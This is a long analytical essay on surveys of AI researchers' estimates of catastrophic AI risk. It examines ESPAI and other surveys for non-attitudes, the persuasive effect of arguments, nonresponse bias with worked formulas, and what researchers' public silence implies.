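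| Outcome | Probability of catastrophe | Agreement with statements about risk |
| Result | Median of 5% with little thought, and 5% or 9% with a lot | Less familiar people saw less risk |

The difference in the outcomes measured is probably the most important. Whether someone thinks a risk is "overstated" depends partly on what they have heard others say about it. A researcher who gives catastrophe a 5 percent chance, and has mostly read warnings that it is likely, can reasonably agree that people overstate the risk. AI Impacts would count the same person among those who see a nontrivial risk. In Field's sample, 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 percent agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least one in five agreed with both.

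Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with safety research more than from disagreement with it. His data fit this explanation, but they also fit the reverse, in which researchers' opinions affect how much they know. Researchers who worry about AI read more about it and learn the terms. A sceptic may have looked at the arguments, found them weak and stopped reading. Neither survey can show which explanation is right, because each measured knowledge and opinion at the same time.

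### What happens when researchers hear the arguments

A better way to learn whether the arguments change minds is to present them and see how people respond. ESPAI does this in a limited way by summarising Stuart Russell's warning about AI systems that do exactly what people ask for. More than half of the 2023 respondents called the problem at least "very important", and 13 percent placed it among the most important in the field.

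These answers show that most respondents take the argument seriously once they have read it, but not whether reading it changed anyone's opinion, since AI Impacts did not record what respondents thought beforehand. People also tend to agree with a summary that sounds reasonable. And a problem can be important without being likely to cause extinction, because engineers may solve it.

The 2023 data might contain an unused experiment on this point. AI Impacts gives many of its questions to random subsets of respondents and asks the direct catastrophe question near the end. If only a random subset read Russell's argument, an analyst could compare their later estimates with everyone else's. If the readers gave higher estimates, that would show that one paragraph can change researchers' views, at least briefly.

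AI Impacts presents another argument in the same way. If AI systems did nearly all research, the argument goes, they would speed up further AI progress, and within five years this feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent thought the argument had about an even chance of being broadly correct. This may reflect genuine uncertainty, but someone without a view would also naturally choose the middle of the scale.

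According to Field, the researcher Vael Gates conducted structured interviews with around 100 AI experts in 2022, presenting standard arguments that AI poses an existential risk and asking for their reactions. Field used a language model to extract the main objections from 42 of the transcripts and turned the nine most common into statements for his survey. In his sample, 42 percent agreed with the objection that AGI is too far away to worry about, and 35 percent agreed with the objection that people could simply switch off a misbehaving system.

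In the interviews, many researchers could give reasons for their scepticism when someone explained the arguments to them. It is less clear whether they had those reasons beforehand, since a researcher who had never considered the question could think of the switch-off objection within seconds. Gates also found that machine learning researchers preferred technical material by people in their own field to more philosophical material, so the source and style of an argument may affect their reaction as much as its content does.

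Field then ran a small experiment. He randomly assigned respondents one of four texts and asked them to rate the nine statements before and after reading:

- an essay by Russell, *Myths and Moonshine*, which is also the source of ESPAI's summary
- an older warning about dangerous technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy
- an excerpt from *Situational Awareness*, a dramatic account of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner
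- a WIRED article about the misuse of AI that did not mention AGI or extinction, as a comparison

Concern rose slightly, but the increase could have been due to chance, and the four texts had similar effects. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed anything short of a large change. Respondents rated Russell's essay the most convincing. Some raised objections like those common in peer review, and one complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

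The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave people far more time. *Forecasting Existential Risks* describes how Karger and colleagues brought together 169 participants in 2022, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 of them experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or existential risk in general. Over several months they made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and read other teams' arguments. The organisers rewarded them for persuading others as well as for accuracy.

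The two groups hardly moved towards each other on AI, the subject on which they disagreed most. By the end, the median AI expert gave a 12 percent chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave about 2 percent. Their medians for extinction caused by AI were 3 and 0.38 percent. Karger and colleagues found it puzzling that people with an incentive to persuade one another did not converge after months of debate.

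This is the strongest available evidence that more exposure to the arguments does not lead everyone to the same estimate. It is weaker evidence about ordinary machine learning researchers, because the superforecasters were not AI researchers and people who sign up for a months-long tournament on human extinction are unusual. Many participants also started with firm views, whereas a researcher who has never considered the question may be much easier to persuade in either direction.

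People who build AI systems also disagree after long exposure. The 25 researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* agreed that AI might improve itself repeatedly but disagreed about when, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at leading AI companies. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* found that, in a self-selected Harvard audience in 2026, 9 of the 15 people with little prior familiarity raised their risk estimates after a talk on AI extinction, while none of the 10 self-described experts did.

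Nobody can predict with confidence what quiet researchers would say if they studied the arguments. The small shifts in Field's experiment and the higher ESPAI median among people who had thought more suggest their estimates would rise somewhat, but the tournament suggests that many sceptics would remain sceptics.

### What a quick estimate is worth

Some critics think these probability estimates have little value no matter how much thought goes into them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made this case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). A forecaster can base a probability on a record of similar events, as an insurer does for house fires, or on a theory that has already made successful predictions. They argue that neither exists for extinction caused by AI, so the estimates are only personal judgments.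 Nobody can check a forecaster's record on such an event either, because it has never happened.

Plenty of evidence shows that AI researchers' forecasts are unreliable. For example, ESPAI's two timing questions produced answers decades apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in a 2025 survey, a quarter of experts gave AI an 81 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30 percent. These experts were forecasting progress in their own field, but extinction also depends on politics, military decisions and the behaviour of companies, on which machine learning researchers have no special expertise.

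In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace accepts much of this. She writes that there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, and that people should treat them as rough estimates and as a reason for more dedicated analysis. She defends collecting them because every policy on AI rests on somebody's guess about the future, and the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than those of whoever is making the decision. She also argues that the survey disproves the frequent claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, which would be a strong reason for the public to relax if it were true.

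Her second reason holds up well, because a few hundred researchers with considered views would be enough to refute a claim about *nobody*, however many others had no opinion. If an analyst counted only the respondents who had thought at least "a lot" about the subject, the median answer would still be 5 or 9 percent, depending on the question.

But this defends only a modest claim. Grace and her co-authors also conclude that concern is "widely held" among AI researchers, and that conclusion depends on how many of the answers are non-attitudes. If half the respondents typed a number without having a view, the survey would still show that many researchers see a real risk, but not that most do.

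Narayanan and Kapoor object to using these numbers as forecasts. A person can sincerely believe something without good grounds, so a researcher's 10 percent can be a poor forecast and still accurately reflect what that researcher thinks. Only that accuracy matters for learning whether quiet researchers dismiss the risk. The objection still partly applies, because people who have no method for reaching a number are more likely to make one up on the spot.

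An improvised answer can still be informed by experience. A structural engineer asked for the first time whether a certain type of bridge could collapse in an earthquake would draw on years of work with bridges. Similarly, a machine learning researcher who has never thought about extinction has watched models fail in unexpected ways and knows how hard it can be to find out why. This experience is relevant to whether people could lose control of more powerful systems, but less relevant to whether such a loss would kill everyone.

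Respondents who had hardly thought about the subject had little reason to be more concerned than their colleagues, but they may not have had real opinions to report. Those who had thought about it a lot probably did have opinions, but they may have thought about it because they were already concerned. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5 percent in both groups. This is some reassurance that neither problem skewed the median much, unless 5 percent is the number anyone would pick for an unlikely disaster.

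### Whether respondents repeat published figures

Someone with no view of their own might also repeat a figure they have seen, as language models probably do. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* asked 241 models ESPAI's general question, and 18 percent of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters.

Researchers could do the same. Newspapers widely reported the 5 percent median in January 2024, and prominent researchers have publicly given figures of 10 percent or more. The ESPAI invitation also links to earlier rounds of the survey. Grace points out that the linked pages don't put extinction first, but a curious recipient could still find the earlier medians before answering.

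Most respondents probably didn't copy their answers, because the answers vary so widely. If respondents were repeating one well-known figure, their answers would cluster around it, as the models' answers did. The middle 90 percent of the models' answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, while the middle 90 percent of the 2023 researchers' answers fell between 0 and 70 percent, with a standard deviation five times as large. However, people may have copied different figures from different sources, and a modest number of copied answers at exactly 5 or 10 percent could move a median without changing the spread much.

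The 2016 respondents gave a median of 5 percent before AI Impacts had published any result for them to repeat. In December 2024, almost a year after the headlines about 5 percent, the median on the general question was 10 percent, so respondents as a group were not simply repeating the survey's last result. It is harder to rule out that they picked up 10 percent from the public debate. AI Impacts already asks random subsets of respondents to explain some of their answers in writing, and it could also ask them where their number came from and whether they had seen anyone else's estimate first.

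## Who does not answer and how much that could change the results

In each of its last two surveys, AI Impacts emailed close to 20,000 researchers, and about 85 percent or more of them did not reply. The medians of 5 and 10 percent come from those who did, and they describe quiet researchers in general only if the people who replied resemble those who did not.

Surveys lose answers through *unit nonresponse*, when an invited person never takes the survey, and *item nonresponse*, when a participant skips a question or leaves before reaching it. In the 2023 round, about 85 percent of the people AI Impacts contacted never took the survey. About 5 percent of the participants were then lost to item nonresponse by the time the survey reached the direct questions on catastrophe.

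### Response rates

| Survey | Invited | Answered | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | – | 352 | somewhat higher than in 2023 |
| ESPAI 2022 | – | 738 | about 17% |
| ESPAI 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |
| University College London, 2024 | 99,516 | 4,260 | 4.3% |
| ESPAI 2024 | 19,874 | 2,052 | 10% |
| Field, 2025 | 1,090 | 111 | 10% |

The teams calculated response rates in different ways. For 2023, AI Impacts left out 1,607 addresses that bounced or failed, and counted anyone who answered at least one question. If it had counted only people who reached the last page, the rate would be 14 percent. The London figure counts only the responses that the team kept for analysis. The 2024 ESPAI figures include people whom AI Impacts invited by mistake, and Portfolio does not report how many of the 19,874 invitations went to them. If those people replied about as often as everyone else,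 the rate among eligible researchers was also 10 percent.

In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace argues that a 15 percent response rate is typical or high for a survey of this kind. She cites Hamilton (2003), which found a median response rate of 26 percent across 199 surveys but lower rates for longer invitation lists, with around 10 percent expected for lists of more than 20,000 people. ESPAI's response rate is therefore normal for a large survey, but surveys with normal response rates can still be biased.

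A low response rate does not by itself show bias. If *r* is the response rate, *s* the share of respondents who hold some view, and *u* the share of nonrespondents who hold it, the survey overstates the view by (1 − *r*) × (*s* − *u*). When the two groups hold the view equally often, this error is zero at any response rate.

A survey with a high response rate can be less accurate than one with a low response rate if people's views affect whether they reply. Suppose 40 percent of a field is worried about AI catastrophe. If every member has the same 10 percent chance of replying, about 40 percent of the replies will come from worried people. If instead 90 percent of the worried members reply and 40 percent of the others do, the response rate will be 60 percent, but 60 percent of respondents will be worried, which overstates the true share by 20 points.

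### People who start and do not finish

Item nonresponse is the easier of the two problems to check, because AI Impacts can see where people stop. In 2023, 97 percent of respondents answered the question about "extremely bad" outcomes and 95 percent answered one of the three direct questions. On average, 96 percent of those who saw an ordinary question answered it, and 90 percent answered the most-skipped one, about when machines could replace AI researchers.

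The 5 percent of participants who didn't answer can't have moved the 2023 medians. Of the 2,778 participants, 2,637 answered a direct question and 141 did not. If all 141 had answered 0, the median of the full group would be at about the 47th percentile of the answers AI Impacts received, which is still 5 percent. Grace also considers a harsher case, in which the least concerned 5 percent leave early and the least concerned 5 percent of those who remain skip the question, and the median is still 5 percent.

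Missing answers could more easily change the 2024 median. Of the 1,580 people in the analysis, 1,489 answered a direct question, and 51 percent of those, or about 760, gave at least 10 percent. If the other 91 had all answered with less than 10 percent, the share would have been 48 percent and the median would have been below 10. There is no reason to think that all 91 were unconcerned, but a result that so few people could reverse should not carry much weight, and neither should the headline that the median doubled.

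Grace also argues that if many researchers had avoided the survey because they guessed it would ask about extinction, many others would have quit when they reached those questions, and hardly anyone did. This is reasonable evidence, but weaker than it looks. Someone who has already spent ten minutes on a questionnaire and been offered $50 has a reason to finish it even if they dislike the questions. The dropout rate also misses people who regret taking part, as Tim van Erven did.

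### The formula for selective response

Unit nonresponse, where people don't answer the survey at all, leaves nothing comparable to count. Researchers can still calculate how strongly the decision to respond would have to depend on people's beliefs to overturn a given result.

For the rest of this section, call a researcher *concerned* if they would give catastrophe at least some chosen probability, such as 10 percent. Let *p* be the true share of concerned researchers in the field, and suppose they are *k* times as likely to answer as the others. For every reply from an unconcerned group of a given size, a concerned group of the same size sends *k* replies. The share of concerned people among respondents is therefore

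*s* = *kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*).

Solving for the true share gives

*p* = *s* / (*s* + *k*(1 − *s*)).

In 2024, 51 percent of respondents were concerned, meaning they put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or more. If concerned researchers were twice as likely to reply as the others, the true share is 0.51 / (0.51 + 2 × 0.49), or 34 percent. If they were three times as likely, it is 26 percent. In that case, 258 of every 1,000 invited researchers would be concerned. If about 20 percent of them replied and 6.6 percent of the others did, the survey would receive 51 concerned answers and 49 unconcerned ones, matching both the 10 percent response rate and the 51 percent share.

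The table applies the formula to four published shares. In each row, *k* compares people at or above that row's threshold with people below it.

| Share among respondents | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 1.5 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 25% (2024, direct questions) | 41% | 26% | 19% | 15% | 10% | 7% |
| At least 10% (2024, direct questions) | 68% | 51% | 41% | 34% | 26% | 17% |
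| At least 5% (2023, "extremely bad") | 73% | 58% | 48% | 41% | 32% | 22% |
| Above zero (2022, "extremely bad") | 86% | 75% | 67% | 60% | 50% | 38% |

The formula works regardless of why people reply, because *k* is only the ratio of the two groups' average response rates. The overall response rate does not appear in the formula, so the same *k* distorts a survey with a 10 percent response rate as much as one with a 50 percent response rate.

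The true median stays at or above a threshold if at least half of all researchers are at or above it, which requires *k* to be no larger than *s* / (1 − *s*). The 2024 median would fall below 10 percent once *k* exceeded 1.04, and the 2023 median for an "extremely bad" outcome would fall below 5 percent once *k* exceeded about 1.4. For the median researcher to give exactly zero, *k* would have to reach 3, because only a quarter of the 2022 respondents entered zero. The 2022 figure comes from an older round and a different question, and Portfolio's account of the 2024 answers does not include the share of zeros or the lower quartile. If about three quarters of the 2024 respondents also gave 1 percent or more, the true median would fall below 1 percent only once *k* exceeded 3.

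Selection too mild for anyone to notice could turn a true median of 2 or 3 percent into the reported 5 percent, the survey's best-known number. The claim that a substantial minority of the field sees a serious risk would hold under much stronger selection. Even with *k* = 5, a sixth of researchers would give catastrophe at least a 10 percent chance, which would be more than 3,000 of the 19,874 people AI Impacts wrote to in 2024, if all of them were eligible.

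### What follows without any assumptions

In January 2024, the commenter lilly criticized the previous autumn's survey in a reply to Grace's forum post about its results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024). Lilly wrote that response rates below about 70 percent generally raise concerns about nonresponse bias, and that some medical journals won't publish surveys below a set rate. *JAMA* asks for more than 60 percent and the *BMJ* for more than 65. Lilly argued that nobody could rule out serious bias at the survey's 15 percent response rate, and was not inclined to change any beliefs about the field because of it.

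The journals' rule has a simple mathematical basis. If 10 percent of a field answers a survey and 51 percent of those respondents are concerned, they make up about 5 percent of the field. The other 90 percent could all be unconcerned or all be concerned, so the true share is somewhere between 5 and 95 percent. At a response rate of 60 percent, the range is 31 to 71 percent. A high response rate limits how large the bias can be, but doesn't remove it.

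By this standard, ESPAI and the other surveys of AI researchers in the table above establish almost nothing about the field. The bounds are logically correct, but they include situations that nobody believes in. For the true share to be 5 percent, every concerned researcher on the 2024 list would have had to reply, including any who never saw the invitation, while only about one in twenty of the others did, which is a *k* of 19. The evidence on which values of *k* are believable comes from how AI Impacts invited people and who responded.

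### What recipients knew when they decided

Recipients first decide whether to open the survey link in an email about "the future of AI progress." Those who open it can look at up to three pages of questions before the software requires an answer, and only the third of these mentions human extinction. Grace reports in the FAQ that about 15 percent of the people who look at the questions leave without answering any. Thomas Dietterich, who read the questions in 2023 and declined to take part, was presumably one of them.

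Of every 100 people who look at the survey, 85 answer, which limits how much selection at this second step could inflate the share who are concerned. In 2023 about 47 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent on the direct questions, so roughly 40 of the 85 were concerned and 45 were not. In the worst case, all 15 who left were unconcerned. Concerned people would then have been 1.33 times as likely to answer as unconcerned people (*k* = 1.33), and the true share of concerned people among those who looked would be 40 percent instead of 47.

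For the overall *k* to be 3, the first step would have to contribute the remaining factor of about 2.25. Researchers worried about catastrophe would have to open an email about AI progress more than twice as often as their colleagues, which seems unlikely if the email really conceals the subject.

Some recipients may still guess the survey's subject. According to the FAQ, they could recognise the organisers, remember an earlier round, or follow links to past results. Only four people mentioned Grace's first name in their written comments in 2024, and two of them said they knew of her. In 2016, when AI Impacts was almost unknown, the response rate was slightly higher than in 2023, and the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5 percent in both years. Grace also expects recognition to vary between groups and to be stronger, for instance, among people who studied in the United States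 than among those who studied in Asia. All the groups she checked in 2023 had medians of at least 5 percent.

In 2022, Grace also varied the affiliations shown in the survey invitations. Some invitations carried the name or logo of the University of Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute (a research centre at Oxford that studied existential risk), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute or AI Impacts, and some had none. Every combination of logos drew replies from 8 to 9 percent of recipients, before reminders brought the total to about 17 percent. The stated affiliations made some difference, but in no sensible pattern. Oxford alone did especially well, and Oxford together with the Future of Humanity Institute did especially badly. Grace says this was not a careful experiment, since she sent small batches one after another and changed other parts of the email as she went.

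Even a careful comparison of response rates could miss a change in who responds. If the logo of an institute that warns of extinction attracted 20 worried researchers and put off 20 sceptical ones, the response rate would stay the same but the median answer would rise. Comparing the answers of people who received different logos would be more useful, although with batches this small it would probably have shown little.

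A 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, which also went to people from NeurIPS and ICML, offers a rough check on whether the AI Impacts name attracts unusually worried respondents. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports further results from that survey, in which 68 percent wanted the field to give AI safety a higher priority, the same share as in AI Impacts' 2022 ESPAI. If the name had attracted unusually worried people, the ESPAI share should have been larger. But Zhang's respondents also gave a lower median probability of an extremely bad outcome, 2 percent compared with 5 percent in the ESPAI, which fits the idea that the name attracts worried people. The surveys were three years apart and worded somewhat differently, so the comparison doesn't strongly support either conclusion.

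### Who stays away, and why

In 2024, AI Impacts included a link in its survey email where people who did not want to take part could say why, and 12 used it. Among other reasons, two of the 12 cited consequences they expected from such research, mentioning its use in advocacy for slowing AI down and attention going to long-term risks at the expense of systemic problems. Grace takes this as a hint that opinion might explain about 10 percent of refusals, though she thinks even that is unlikely. She also points out that people who say they have no time may be partly expressing an opinion, because they might have found the time if the subject had worried them more.

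With 90 percent of invited researchers not answering, 10 percent of nonrespondents would be 9 percent of everyone invited. If that 9 percent were all unconcerned and everyone else resembled the respondents, the share giving at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe in 2024 would fall only from 51 to 46 percent. But twelve volunteers are a very poor sample of the nearly 18,000 nonrespondents, and they are the few who cared enough to explain.

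Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that she ignored the 2023 invitation because she generally doesn't answer strangers who email her to ask for more work. She suspects that those who reply get less email or are keen to be heard, and are therefore more junior. Her reason has nothing to do with extinction, so refusals like hers would bias the results only if busy or senior people held different views about it.

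Grace and colleagues looked up public details for a large number of people who did not respond to the 2023 survey, to see which groups were missing. They reported that most groups responded at similar rates. The FAQ describes two groups that differed in both response rate and opinions. Women responded at about 66 percent of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who took their undergraduate degree in Asia responded at 84 percent of the overall rate, expected HLMI sooner, and gave higher median probabilities of extinction or disempowerment.

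Neither exception can change the overall share much. Women were about a tenth of the people invited, so at their lower response rate they made up roughly 6.6 percent of respondents. If they were 10 points less likely than men to answer at least 10 percent, weighting them correctly would lower the overall share by a third of a point (3.4 percent of the sample times 10 points). If researchers educated in Asia were half of the people invited, they would be 42 percent of respondents. If they were also 10 points more likely than others to answer at least 10 percent, weighting them correctly would raise the overall share by 0.8 points.

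Joshua Blake, another commenter on the forum post, suggested making such corrections by weighting, so that each woman's answer would count about one and a half times. He expected this to have little effect on the results, apart from somewhat wider distributions. But weighting corrects only for differences that the team can measure. If worried researchers reply more often than unworried ones among both women and men, the weighted figure is as biased as the raw one. Demographic checks can't detect this kind of bias, which is the kind the survey's critics have in mind.

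Nonresponse is also separate from *coverage*, which is who was on the list to begin with. Mitchell objected that the chosen venues omit the leading conferences on AI and ethics. The likely shortage of frontier-company staff in the 2024 sample is also a coverage problem. If these employees made up 5 percent of the field and were missing entirely, including them would put the 2024 share between 48 and 53 percent, depending on whether none or all of them were concerned. Employees who publish nothing are outside the definition of a quiet researcher, so their absence matters more to someone who wants to know what the people building the most capable systems think.

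### How large the effect could plausibly be

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, took the other side of the forum argument and asked how large lilly thought the bias was. He calculated that if concerned researchers were three times as likely to answer, the roughly 40 percent of respondents who gave at least a 10 percent chance would represent only about 20 percent of the field. He wrote that this would be a significant revision, but probably comparable to the survey's other sources of error.

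He found a threefold effect implausible and would have been surprised even by a twofold one, for three reasons. First, the invitation had been about progress in AI, so there was no obvious way for opinions on extinction to affect replies so strongly. Second, he mentioned the "piranha problem", a statistician's argument against believing in many large effects at once. If one loosely related opinion could double someone's chance of replying, dozens of other traits should be able to do so too, and they would interfere with one another like piranhas in a tank. Third, the largest demographic differences in the 2023 data were around 1.5 times, for example between academics and industry staff or between junior and senior authors. He took 1.5 as his starting estimate for the effect of views on risk, in either direction, which would make the true figure 30 or 50 percent instead of 40.

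Lilly agreed that AI Impacts was right to keep the invitation vague, but did not think this was enough. Lilly argued that respondents probably earn less than nonrespondents, so they are more likely to be young academics, and that they are more likely to have heard of the earlier surveys. Lilly's doubts about the result came from two computer science professors, one of whom had said that the survey did not match the level of concern among friends and colleagues. Grace had asked why this was a less biased source than the survey.

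Her question is fair. A professor's friends are a small, non-random sample, and if people in the field misjudge what their colleagues think, a professor's impression will be wrong in the same way. But although lilly's evidence is weak, that does not mean *k* is 1. Christiano's estimate of 1.5, applied in the direction that lilly fears, would bring the 2023 median for an extremely bad outcome just below 5 percent.

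AI safety specialists seem to account for only a small part of the result. Grace thinks they probably are more likely to take part, and a handful of people even wrote to check that their safety-minded colleagues had been invited. Such specialists would presumably all be among the 10.3 percent of 2023 respondents who reported "a great deal" of thought about smarter-than-human machines. Even if everyone in that group gave at least 10 percent on the direct questions, removing them would lower the share of respondents who did so only from 47 to 41 percent. People who had thought little about the subject also gave a median of 5 percent. These figures don't show whether sceptics stayed away, since a researcher who found the arguments silly and skipped the survey would be in neither group. Some sceptics did take part, since about a quarter of the 2022 respondents answered zero.

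Given these points, a *k* between 1 and 1.5 seems most likely, 2 is possible, and 3 would require a mechanism that nobody has proposed. If *k* is between 1 and 2, about a third to a half of the researchers on the 2024 list would have given catastrophe at least a 10 percent chance. The range would be wider if unconcerned researchers were more likely to respond, which nothing rules out.

Christiano also thought nonresponse is less of a problem for comparisons, such as which risks worry researchers more or how opinion changes over time, because the same bias affects both sides. This holds for changes over time only if *k* stays constant. If opinion in the field had not changed between 2023 and 2024, a 17 percent increase in *k*, for example from 1.2 to 1.4, would have produced the whole rise from about 47 to 51 percent in the share of respondents giving at least 10 percent on the direct questions.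 A change that large in *k* could easily happen when a survey's response rate falls by a third in a year.

### What a better study would do

Grace lists nonresponse as a real limitation of the survey and suggests paying some respondents much more than $50 to see whether their answers differ. A small increase may not help, since offering $100 in 2022 "if anything" lowered the response rate. Lilly thought the drop was probably chance, and had proposed offering $100 to a random 4,000 people. If 30 percent replied, this would cost $120,000, compared with about $139,000 to pay the 2,778 participants $50 each.

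Spending the money on a small random sample of nonrespondents would be more informative. After the ordinary survey closes, AI Impacts could draw 500 of them at random, offer each $500, follow up by telephone, and ask only one of the direct questions and how much thought they had given the subject. Suppose 300 reply, which would be an excellent result, and 35 percent of them give at least a 10 percent chance. If the main survey had the 2024 figures, the estimate for the whole list would be 0.10 × 51 + 0.90 × 35, or about 37 percent. Depending on the views of the 200 who still refused, the true figure could be anywhere from 24 to 60 percent, apart from sampling error. That range is wide, but much narrower than 5 to 95 percent, and the payments would total $150,000.

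People who answer only one question on the short form might give different numbers from people who reach the same question after fifteen minutes of questions about AI. AI Impacts would therefore also have to send the short form to a random part of the original list. Otherwise, it could mistake an effect of the questionnaire for a difference between people.

AI Impacts could also easily test whether concerned researchers are keener to take part, if it kept the date of each reply. In 2022 the first emails brought in 8 or 9 percent and reminders roughly doubled that, so about half of the respondents replied only after a reminder. If concerned researchers are keener, early respondents should give higher estimates of the risk than late ones. Late respondents are only a stand-in for people who never reply, but a steady fall in the estimates from the first week to the last would be a warning that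 non-respondents are less concerned.

The second test uses the signatories of the May 2023 public statement on extinction risk. AI Impacts knows whom it invited to its 2023 survey and whom it paid or heard from, so it could count the signatories it invited and calculate what fraction took part. If 30 percent of those signatories and 15 percent of the other invited researchers answered, *k* for publicly worried researchers would be 2. This would replace guesses based on conversations with colleagues. The count would also show how much of the sample had already taken a public position.

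## What researchers say in public compared with what they report privately

The survey results describe quiet researchers only if most respondents are quiet. None of the surveys discussed so far reports asking respondents whether they had taken a public position on catastrophic AI risk, so we have to infer that most are quiet from a comparison of numbers, which is lopsided enough to support the inference.

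### How many respondents could have spoken out

AI Impacts emailed close to 20,000 authors in each of its last two survey rounds, and about half of the 2024 respondents put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or more. If the same share of everyone invited held that view, that would be about 10,000 researchers.

The best-known public declaration of concern is the one-sentence statement of May 2023, whose signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, puts their number in the hundreds. If there were 500 signatories, all on AI Impacts' list of published researchers, they would make up one in twenty of the estimated 10,000 concerned researchers on that list. This assumption is generous, because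 some signed as company executives and may have published nothing. If concerned researchers were five times as likely as their colleagues to answer the survey, the estimate of 10,000 would fall to about 3,400, which is still far more than the number of signatories.

Signatories could make up a large part of the sample only if they responded at a far higher rate than other invitees. If all 500 had been invited to the 2024 survey and had replied, they would be 32 percent of the 1,580 people in the analysis. If 20 percent had replied, twice the ordinary rate, they would be about 100 people, or 6 percent.

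Researchers can also take a position in a blog post or on social media, and one survey gives a rough upper limit on how many do. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. It found that 18 percent of respondents routinely posted about research on Twitter, 58 percent followed discussions there without posting often, and 21 percent hardly used it. Even if every routine poster had written about AI catastrophe, they would make up less than a fifth of respondents, though some occasional posters may have written about it too. Frequent posters are probably rarer in the field than in the survey, because 37 percent of the sample found the survey through Twitter.

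Most ESPAI respondents were therefore almost certainly quiet when they answered. The latest answers date from December 2024, and many AI researchers have made public statements since then, so some respondents may no longer be quiet.

### What silence shows

When few researchers on either side speak out, a researcher's silence is only weak evidence that the researcher isn't worried. If 2 percent of concerned researchers and 1 percent of dismissive ones speak out, then 98 percent of the concerned and 99 percent of the dismissive stay silent. Learning that a particular researcher is silent therefore multiplies the odds that this person is concerned by 98/99, or about 0.99. If the odds were even beforehand, the probability falls from 50 to 49.7 percent.

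If no more than 5 percent of researchers who are frightened of an AI catastrophe speak out, and no more than 5 percent of those who dismiss the danger do, a researcher's silence changes the odds that they are frightened by about 5 percent at most, in either direction. So silence is very weak evidence that a researcher is secretly frightened or that they think the danger is nonsense.

The table adds a third group, people with no settled view, and uses invented shares to show who stays silent.

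| Invented field | Share of the field | Chance of speaking out | Share of the silent | Share of those who speak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 40% | 2% | 39.6% | 73% |
| Dismissive | 30% | 1% | 30.0% | 27% |
| No settled view | 30% | 0% | 30.3% | 0% |

Nearly three quarters of the machine learning researchers who speak publicly are concerned about AI catastrophe. But almost all researchers stay quiet, so the quiet ones have almost the same mix of views as the whole field. A fair sample of the field is therefore close to a fair sample of quiet researchers, and getting a fair sample matters much more than excluding the few who are outspoken.

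Silence is more informative in a group whose members usually say what they think. On a small safety team, perhaps 60 percent of the worried members would publish their worries and 10 percent of the unworried would publish their reasons for calm. If half the team were worried, a silent member would have about a 31 percent chance of being worried. Few machine learning researchers work on such teams. Most write papers on other subjects, and nobody expects them to mention extinction.

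### Whether researchers misjudge their colleagues

Researchers may mistake one another's silence for a lack of concern. If half the members of a department privately gave catastrophe a 10 percent chance but nobody mentioned it, each worried member might conclude that the others weren't worried and stay quiet for fear of looking foolish. The unworried members would also assume that their colleagues weren't worried. Psychologists call this *pluralistic ignorance*, meaning that members of a group misjudge what most of the others believe. If it keeps concerned researchers quiet, surveys should find that researchers underestimate how many of their colleagues are concerned.

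In May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, Michael's team ran the NLP Community Metasurvey, which asked people whether they agreed with a series of statements and what share of the field they thought would agree. The team got the idea from surveys of philosophers, whose organisers suspected that the accepted wisdom in a field often reflects what most people believe most others think.

The target group was the 6,323 people who had co-authored at least two papers at the main computational linguistics venues in the previous three years. Of the 480 respondents, 327 met this condition, about 5 percent of the target group, and the published results cover only those 327. Of these, 67 percent were men, 58 percent lived in the United States, 73 percent worked at universities, and 41 percent were faculty or senior managers. Americans make up only 35 percent of the members of the Association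 for Computational Linguistics, while people from Asia and the Pacific make up 26 percent of members but were only 8 percent of respondents.

The team advertised the survey on Twitter, on mailing lists and at a conference in Dublin, and wrote personally to some senior authors, whereas AI Impacts sent private links to a fixed list. It promised to give ten dollars to a charity for each respondent. This kind of recruitment favours well-connected people who like debating the state of their field.

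Respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree. There was no neutral option, but they could answer that the question was ill-posed, that they knew too little, or that they preferred not to say. People without an opinion could therefore avoid taking a side, an option ESPAI does not offer in the same form. The published percentages exclude people who gave one of those three other answers, who were under a fifth of respondents on every question.

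The conference version of Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2023) compares the share of respondents who agreed with each statement to the share that respondents predicted would agree. One statement was that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war | 36% | 37% |
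| Automation could plausibly change society as much as the Industrial Revolution | 73% | 57% |
| AGI should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% | 56% |
| Most NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 67% | 48% |
| Larger versions of existing techniques could solve any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |

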